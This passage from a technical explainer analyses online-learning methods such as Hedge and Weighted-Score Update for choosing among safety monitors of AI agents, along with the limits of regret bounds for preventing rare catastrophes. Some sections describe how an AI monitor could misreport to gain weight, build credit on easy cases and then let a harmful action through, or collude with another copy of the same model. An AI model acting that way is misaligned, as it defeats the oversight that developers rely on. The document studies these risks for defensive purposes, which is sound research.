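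If the learner then switches to B and the developer trains on B's verdicts too, B may lose its value in the same way. The developer can avoid this by keeping some monitors permanently out of training, but must also not repeatedly use those monitors' verdicts to choose between trained models. Such selection favours models that the monitors fail to flag, even without direct training on the verdicts.

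Batching alone doesn't solve the problem, because a change to the model's weights doesn't fade after $m$ rounds. The developer would also have to restore a saved copy of the model before each batch, which is practical in an experiment but defeats the purpose of training.

### Monitors that gain from being selected

The candidates may respond to the selection too. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want as much weight as possible, such as polling companies whose reputation depends on a public ranking. Each forecaster privately believes that an event has probability $b$, but may report a different probability $p$.

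Whether honesty pays depends on the loss. If the loss is the distance between the report and the true outcome, the forecaster expects to lose

$$b(1-p)+(1-b)\,p=b+(1-2b)\,p.$$

This expected loss is linear in $p$, so it is always lowest at 0 or 1. A monitor that believed an action had a 49% chance of being harmful would report 0. If a second monitor were certain of harm and reported 1, the two reports would average 50%, although the average belief was 74.5%. With squared loss, the expected loss is lowest when the monitor reports its belief, $p=b$. Losses with this property are called *proper*.

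Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that with squared loss, forecasters who care only about their weight have no reason to misreport if weighted majority multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\ell$. With the distance loss, no natural algorithm can make regret per round tend to zero, where regret is measured against what the best forecaster would have lost by reporting honestly. Their best randomized method that gives forecasters no reason to misreport has a long-run loss of at most 2.62 times the best forecaster's loss. Randomized weighted majority approaches a factor of 1 when forecasters are honest.

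This problem arises when monitors report graded scores. If a monitor can only flag or allow, and the developer's loss is 1 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm, the verdict that minimises the monitor's expected loss also minimises the developer's.

### Making honest reports pay

A forecaster may care less about its raw weight than about its probability of being chosen, which also depends on the other weights. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that even squared loss can then reward misreporting. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 while all the others report 0. If the event occurs, the others lose a lot of weight, so the first forecaster's weight is a larger share of the total. It therefore gains by doing especially well in that case, and reports more than 0.5. With three forecasters and a learning rate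 of 0.5, its best report is about 0.53. With eight forecasters and the running example's rate of 0.041, it is about 0.508, so the distortion can be very small.

Freeman and colleagues remove it with an algorithm called Weighted-Score Update (WSU), which updates the probabilities directly:

$$p_{t+1,i}=p_{t,i}\left(1-\eta\Big(\ell_{t,i}-\sum_jp_{t,j}\ell_{t,j}\Big)\right).$$

A candidate gains probability when its loss is below the weighted average and loses probability when its loss is above it. These changes cancel out, so the probabilities still add up to 1 and the learner doesn't need to rescale them. Each candidate's next probability falls linearly with its own loss, so under any proper loss a candidate maximises its expected next probability by reporting honestly.

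WSU's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or about 288 for 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, compared with a bound of 102 for Hedge. Under bandit feedback, the regret bound for Freeman and colleagues' truthful algorithm grows like $T^{2/3}$, while EXP3's grows like $\sqrt T$. In experiments on data from a forecasting contest, the truthful algorithms had almost the same regret as the standard ones they were based on, although WSU did worse than the best that Hedge can achieve with squared loss.

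These guarantees cover candidates that optimize only for the next round. For candidates that also optimize for later rounds, *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes an earlier result that, under a method equivalent to Hedge, they have no incentive to misreport by more than order $1/\sqrt T$. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method that makes exact honesty optimal for such candidates while keeping regret sublinear, of order $\sqrt{TN}$.

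### When monitors are themselves AI models

A fixed classifier's weight doesn't affect its verdicts. The theory becomes relevant if a company can adjust its monitor's scores and is paid according to how often developers use the monitor. It could also apply to a language model whose training rewards it for being selected. If developers repeatedly copy high-weight monitors and discard the rest, they select for any way of reporting that raises a monitor's weight, even if no one is deliberately strategic.

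The guarantees also require the developer to score monitors against true outcomes. If the developer uses a reference answer instead, a monitor that acts to increase its weight does best by predicting that answer, even when the answer is wrong.

Proper losses also fail to ensure honesty when a monitor has a stronger interest in something else, such as letting another copy of the same model complete a harmful action. Suppose WSU runs with 8 monitors and the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, and it gives one monitor a probability of 0.5. If that monitor reports 0 for an action it knows is harmful, and every other monitor reports 1, its probability falls only to about 0.496.

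## What low regret does and does not guarantee about safety

The system may be unsafe even if nothing reacts to the developer's choice of monitor, every true outcome is available, and Hedge achieves the low regret its proof guarantees. The learner's total loss is the best monitor's loss plus the regret, and the theorems limit only the regret.

### A pool without a good monitor

Suppose that each of the 8 monitors in the running example catches only 1 of the 10 harmful actions and raises no false alarms. The best monitor's loss is then 9, so a learner with zero regret lets 9 harmful actions through. The audits used to update the weights also show how many harmful actions each monitor missed, so the developer should track the best monitor's loss as well as the regret.

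Adding a very cautious candidate, such as one that flags everything, does not solve this. Its loss would be 99.9, so Hedge would soon give it almost no weight. This result follows from the developer's own loss function, which scores nine misses as far better than 9,990 false alarms. If the developer disagrees with that ranking, the losses assigned to misses and false alarms are wrong, and no selection algorithm can correct them.

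### Which errors make up the total

With the original pool, Hedge's general regret bound is 102, far above the loss of 10 from never flagging anything. The small-loss bound limits the total loss to about 8.6. Since each miss adds 1, the learner could stay within that limit and still let through an average of eight of the 10 harmful actions, compared with two for the best monitor.

The total loss also doesn't show which harmful actions got through. Suppose that nine of ten harmful actions delete files that are easy to restore, and the tenth leaks the company's customer database. A learner that catches the nine and misses the leak has a loss of 1 plus the loss from its false alarms. This could easily be lower than the best monitor's loss, even though the learner missed the action that mattered most.

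If the developer rescales the losses so that the leak has a loss of 1 and a deleted file has a loss of 0.001, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Even if one of the 8 monitors is perfect, the small-loss bound is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, which is equivalent to two leaks in a run that contains only one. Because losses must lie between 0 and 1, the bound always allows about $\ln N$ times the worst possible loss. That is negligible if the worst loss can occur thousands of times, but not if it can occur only once.

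### The case for online guarantees

Some AI alignment researchers have nevertheless argued that regret bounds are a good way to state what an AI system can do. They wanted to reason in advance about safety methods built on a powerful predictor, so they needed a precise meaning for "predicts well". Under a regret bound, the predictor does about as well as the best member of some comparison class on whatever sequence of cases occurs. If the class contains every strategy that a person could carry out, the bound amounts to a claim of at least human-level prediction. The bound does not assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. This matters because a deployed system often meets cases unlike those in its training, and these are the cases that worry safety researchers most.

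Proponents of this argument call its model crude, because even an algorithm designed to have a regret bound usually behaves quite differently from what the bound alone suggests. They also accept that the argument requires feedback. If people can never find out the right answer to some kind of question, a regret bound can't show that the system answers such questions correctly.

### Credit earned on trivial predictions

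The same researchers raised a more serious objection. Suppose a predictor is as good as a person overall, but much better at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it predicts the detail correctly, it gains a little on the person. It could then get an important question badly wrong and still have no regret. If there are more trivial details than important questions, it could get every important question wrong.

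The running example has the same weakness. The best monitor's loss of 3 comes from 2 misses and 100 false alarms. A system with 3 misses and no false alarms also has a loss of 3, so it has zero regret even though it let through one more harmful action. If the best monitor had raised 800 false alarms instead of 100, its loss would have been 10, and a system that never flagged anything would have had zero regret. The loss function determines how many false alarms a system must avoid to make up for one more miss. Here the number is 100, but it would be 1 if every error counted equally.

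Hedge does not strategically build up a good record to offset a later failure. The objection that a system might do so applies when the developer knows only that the system's regret is low. It could also apply to a monitor that is itself a capable AI model, since the monitor could gain weight by judging easy actions correctly and then use that weight to let a particular action through.

One remedy is to enlarge the comparison class to include simple modifications of the predictor. If a predictor were accurate only on trivial details, a person who used it for those and relied on their own judgement for important questions would do much better than the predictor alone. Low regret against that combination therefore rules out this kind of failure, though the researcher who proposed the remedy found it unsatisfying. A simpler version works for monitors if the developer can tell in advance which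 actions are critical. The developer runs a separate copy of Hedge on those actions, so that good results on routine ones can't offset mistakes on critical ones. But each copy then has less evidence. If only 2 of the 10 harmful actions are critical, the bound is 2.1 even with a perfect monitor in the pool, which allows the learner to miss both.

### Trusting the next answer

A later debate about the same research programme was about whether a regret bound justifies trusting a system's next answers. A critic pointed out that if total regret can never exceed a limit of order $\sqrt T$, a developer might let the system reach that limit during training. The system would then make almost no errors after deployment, even if conditions changed.

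The reply was that this is infeasible because the developer would need to know the exact limit and find every possible mistake during training. The critic then concluded that if regret is currently 1,000 below the proven limit, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without violating the bound. The programme's author accepted this, which means that a guaranteed correct answer would take 1,001 attempts.

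In the running example, the small-loss bound allows a regret of 5.6. If the learner has matched the best monitor so far, the bound alone would allow it to miss the next five harmful actions, even if the best monitor catches them all. A developer who runs Hedge knows more than the bound, because the weights give the exact probability of following each monitor next. If one monitor has 99% of the weight, the learner will almost certainly follow it, but regret doesn't show whether that monitor is about to make a mistake.

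The author defended an average guarantee as enough for some tasks. Suppose a system searches another model for dangerous behaviour thousands of times. If the system fails 10% of the time, 10% of the searches are useless, but the other 90% can still find the behaviour. This doesn't mean that the model being searched will fail 10% of the time. Many moderately reliable tests can therefore support a strong conclusion about one model, provided that the failures aren't concentrated on the tests that would have revealed the behaviour, and that someone can confirm the behaviour once a test finds it. Blocking an agent's actions is different, because a second attempt doesn't help once a harmful action has run.

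The critic's last point was that the system may use up the rest of its allowance after deployment, when new conditions cause new errors and it needs more human feedback. That feedback may be far too slow to keep up with the AI. The author agreed that this could happen and added that the same is true of any machine learning system.

### Choosing well and reducing harm

Low regret also doesn't show that acting on a flag reduces harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI's data, hardware and models, and intervenes when an estimate is too high. One of their theorems gives a condition for expected risk to fall. Let $p$ be the probability that an intervention works, $B$ the reduction in risk when it does, and $A$ the most that risk can grow when it doesn't. Expected risk does not increase if

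$$p\ge\frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If a successful intervention reduces risk by 0.1 and an unsuccessful one lets it grow by 0.3, interventions have to work at least 75% of the time to keep risk from growing on average. Banerjee and Raju write that properties like this success rate are "not implied by low policy regret or good prediction" and need separate evidence. The policy here is the rule that chooses interventions. A developer could select the best monitor every time and still fail to prevent harm, for example because the agent repeats a blocked action in a form that gets through.

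### Staying close to a trusted default

The algorithms in the rest of this section try to give stronger assurance than ordinary regret. COMPASS-Hedge, by Hu and colleagues, does so relative to one monitor that the developer already trusts. It has three bounds, given here without their constants:

| Compared with | Bound on expected regret | Assumption about the losses |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted default | $\log^2T$ | none |
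| The best candidate, adversarial losses | $\sqrt{T\log N}\,\log^2T$ | limited reaction to the learner's past choices |
| The best candidate, random losses | $\log N\,\log^2T/\Delta$ | fixed distribution and a single best candidate, ahead by $\Delta$ |

The learner mixes the default with an ordinary copy of Hedge and gives Hedge a larger share only after the default has clearly fallen behind. It works in *stages*, each with a budget $b$ for Hedge's regret. Within a stage, Hedge's share starts at $1/b$ and roughly doubles each time some candidate beats the default by more than $2b$. With a budget of 8, the phases of a stage look like this:

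| Phase | Hedge's share | Most the learner can lose relative to the default | Approximate gain over the default when the phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.0 | – |

The third column is Hedge's share times the budget, since Hedge can't trail the default by more than its regret. The last column follows from the rule that a phase ends when some candidate has beaten the default by more than 16. Hedge is within 8 of that candidate, so it has beaten the default by more than 8, and the learner's gain is Hedge's share of that lead.

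By the start of phase 4, the learner has gained about 6.4 and risks 7.1, so it can end up only about 0.7 behind the default. The same holds in every phase, apart from small overshoots that add up to a logarithmic term. If Hedge's regret exceeds the budget, a new stage begins with a budget about twice as large or more. There are at most about $\log T$ stages, each adding about $\log T$ to the regret, which explains the $\log^2T$ in the first bound. (The abstract calls this regret constant up to logarithmic factors.)

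COMPASS-Hedge needs full information, which Hu and colleagues consider natural in fields such as finance, where anyone can look up how every asset performed. In one experiment, they used stocks as the candidates and an index fund as the safe comparison, with daily S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2024. COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to the fund, while two standard versions of Hedge fell well behind it. Share prices are much easier to observe than harm from an AI agent, so the result provides little evidence about rare harm.

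The guarantee is also weak for the running example. Even without the guarantee's constants, $\log^2T$ is about 85 for 10,000 actions. The first budget is 2, so the learner doesn't increase Hedge's share until the default's total loss exceeds another monitor's by more than 4. Ignoring false alarms, the default would have to miss five harmful actions that the other monitor caught, or half of all the harmful actions in the run.

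For a run this short, unequal starting weights work better. If the trusted monitor starts with 90% of the weight and the learning rate is 0.235, Freund and Schapire's bound limits the learner's total loss to about 1.12 times the trusted monitor's loss plus 0.5. That limit is 3.9 if the trusted monitor's loss is 3, and 8.4 if it is 7. The extra 12% grows with the trusted monitor's loss, so COMPASS-Hedge has the better guarantee when that loss is large.

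### Asking for help before acting

Staying close to a default limits extra losses on average, but a single irreversible mistake may be unacceptable. If one of the 8 monitors is perfect, the learner can avoid every miss by flagging an action whenever any remaining monitor flags it and discarding every monitor that raised a false alarm. The perfect monitor is never discarded, so the learner catches every harmful action and blocks at most seven harmless ones. This again requires investigating blocked actions. Without a perfect monitor, the guarantee no longer holds, because the rule might discard the only monitor that would catch a later attack.

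Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the perfect monitor with a mentor whom the learner can consult before it acts. For an AI agent, the mentor could be a human reviewer. They argue that ordinary regret bounds assume that every mistake is recoverable, since the learner may make any number of costly mistakes as long as the average tends to zero. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these numbers. Their regret compares the mentor's product with the learner's:

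$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}}-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{learner}}.$$

A small average risk per action can produce a large overall risk, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it on each action. If each action has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over 10,000 actions is about $2\times10^{-44}$. Even if the risk per action is one in 10,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to tend to zero, not just the regret per round.

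The paper first proves that no learner can guarantee low regret in general if it consults the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. Its regret can approach 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides situations into many kinds. In each kind, one of two actions is safe, and learning which one reveals nothing about the other kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and the learner acts 10,000 times and asks the mentor 100 questions. Its questions leave at least 900 kinds uncovered, and in those it can only guess. In the paper's construction, a wrong guess adds an average risk of at most 0.025%, but with about 4,500 wrong guesses the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 32%. That chance falls towards zero with longer runs and suitably chosen kinds.

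The learner can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and if experience carries over between similar situations. The second condition, *local generalization*, says that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in another adds a risk of at most some constant times the distance between the two. The algorithm then works as follows:

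1. It keeps a weight for each rule that the mentor might be following and draws one, as in Hedge.
2. In a random sample of rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and updates the weights of all the rules.
3. In every other round, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action that the drawn rule recommends. If it finds one, it takes that action. If not, it asks the mentor.

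Hedge limits how often the learner differs from the mentor, and step 3 limits how dangerous each difference can be. Together they make the total regret tend to zero, while the learner consults the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that must also perform well while their actions permanently change their surroundings. In one example, a learner chooses between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, the learner cannot tell which is which without trying one. The same obstacle makes low policy regret impossible when one early choice has permanent effects. A mentor removes this obstacle because the learner can ask what to do instead of testing either action.

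They prove that an algorithm with a small enough total regret for avoiding catastrophe also has low regret for reward. The reward regret is at most $T+1$ times the catastrophe regret, roughly because a learner that leaves the mentor's path can lose at most 1 in each remaining round. Reward regret compares what the learner and the mentor would each collect on their own paths, so if the learner ruined its prospects in the first round, the rewards it lost as a result would count as regret even if it acted as well as possible afterwards.

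The weakness is the number of questions. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the learner consults the mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the bound on extra catastrophe risk shrinks at the same rate apart from a logarithmic factor. Without constants, this factor is:

| Numbers describing a situation | 10,000 actions | 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
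| 10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

An AI agent's situation takes far more than 100 numbers to describe, so under this bound the reviewer might have to approve nearly everything. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve with time in such cases and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

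The learner must also measure similarity perfectly, which is about as hard as building a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Two delete commands may differ by one character, yet one clears a temporary folder and the other erases an entire disk. A useful measure has to treat them as very different, and an attacker will look for pairs that the measure wrongly treats as similar.

Finally, the learner is still only guaranteed to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is careless. In their first paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no nearly always safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

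### Making an agent wary of anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also relies on mentors, but builds the caution into the agent instead of the selection of monitors. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for a reward as low as $-M$, where $M$ is large. Once it has learned to expect rewards near the top of the range, it believes that trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects from its own best plan falls to $-1$ or below.

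If the agent thinks that a plan leads to permanent rewards of $-M$ with probability $p$, the plan's value is at most

$$(1-p)-Mp=1-(M+1)\,p.$$

With $M=1{,}999$, a probability of 0.1% is enough to bring this down to $-1$. The agent's prior covers every computable model of its environment, including models in which the first occurrence of some event changes everything for the worse. The simpler the event is to describe, the more weight these models get. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never triggers an event before a mentor has done so, provided that

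$$M\ge2^{K+C},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant.

The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, less often over time, so that it can learn strategies it would never try by itself. As a result, it does about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ rounds.

Unlike ordinary regret bounds, this guarantee covers the first occurrence of an event. But each additional bit in the event's description doubles the required $M$, and the proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $M$. Covering descriptions 10 bits longer therefore raises that limit about a thousandfold. For harm that has no short description, such as a subtle flaw in otherwise good code, the required $M$ may be too large to be practical.

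The agent is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly. It avoids new things, good or bad, so it can't reach results that require doing something no mentor has done. The guarantee also doesn't prevent it from building a successor without the same caution, a problem Ebtekar and Cohen leave open.

### Setting a ceiling on the error rate

A developer can also give up comparisons and test each monitor against a fixed limit. Suppose that harmful actions may get past the monitor in at most a share $\theta$ of all actions. The developer starts with a score of 1, audits randomly chosen actions and multiplies the score after each audit by

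$$1+\lambda(\theta-x),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the audit finds a harmful action that the monitor allowed and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda$, which is positive and at most $1/(1-\theta)$, controls how strongly each audit counts. If the true rate is $\theta$ or higher, the score can't be expected to grow. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, then says that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every audit and approve the monitor as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of approving one that exceeds the limit.

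This guarantee is absolute, not relative to the other monitors in the pool. If no monitor is good enough, Hedge would still pick the best one, but this procedure will probably approve none of them, and the developer can keep sending every action to a human.

However, showing that a monitor meets such a ceiling takes many audits when harm is rare. In the running example, 0.1% of actions are harmful, so even a monitor that never flags anything meets a ceiling of 0.1%. Approval at that ceiling still takes about 3,000 audits without a miss, and a useful ceiling would have to be lower, which takes more. With the largest permitted $\lambda$, a single miss permanently reduces the score to zero. With $\lambda=0.8$, approval takes about 3,750 audits without a miss, and each miss adds about 2,000. To test all 8 monitors and keep the overall risk of a wrong approval at 5%, the developer has to require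 a score of 160 instead of 20 for each monitor. That takes about 5,070 audits without a miss at the largest $\lambda$, although in shadow mode the same audits count for every monitor.

A developer can use planted attacks to put an upper limit on the share of harmful actions that a monitor misses, and this takes far fewer cases. If the monitor catches all 59 of 59 planted attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate on attacks of that kind is below 5%. The result applies to real attacks only as far as they resemble the planted ones.

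Cheaper labels can also help. Banerjee and Raju describe prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones to produce a lower bound on a system's current risk. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. This bound can show that a system has become too dangerous, but approving a monitor as safe requires an upper bound.

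The main strength of regret bounds is that they hold for any sequence of actions. The ceiling lacks this strength because it assumes that future actions resemble the audited ones. If an attacker finds a new method after approval, the ceiling no longer applies. Hedge's regret bound still applies, but if every monitor in the pool misses the new attack, the learner can let all of it through without any regret.
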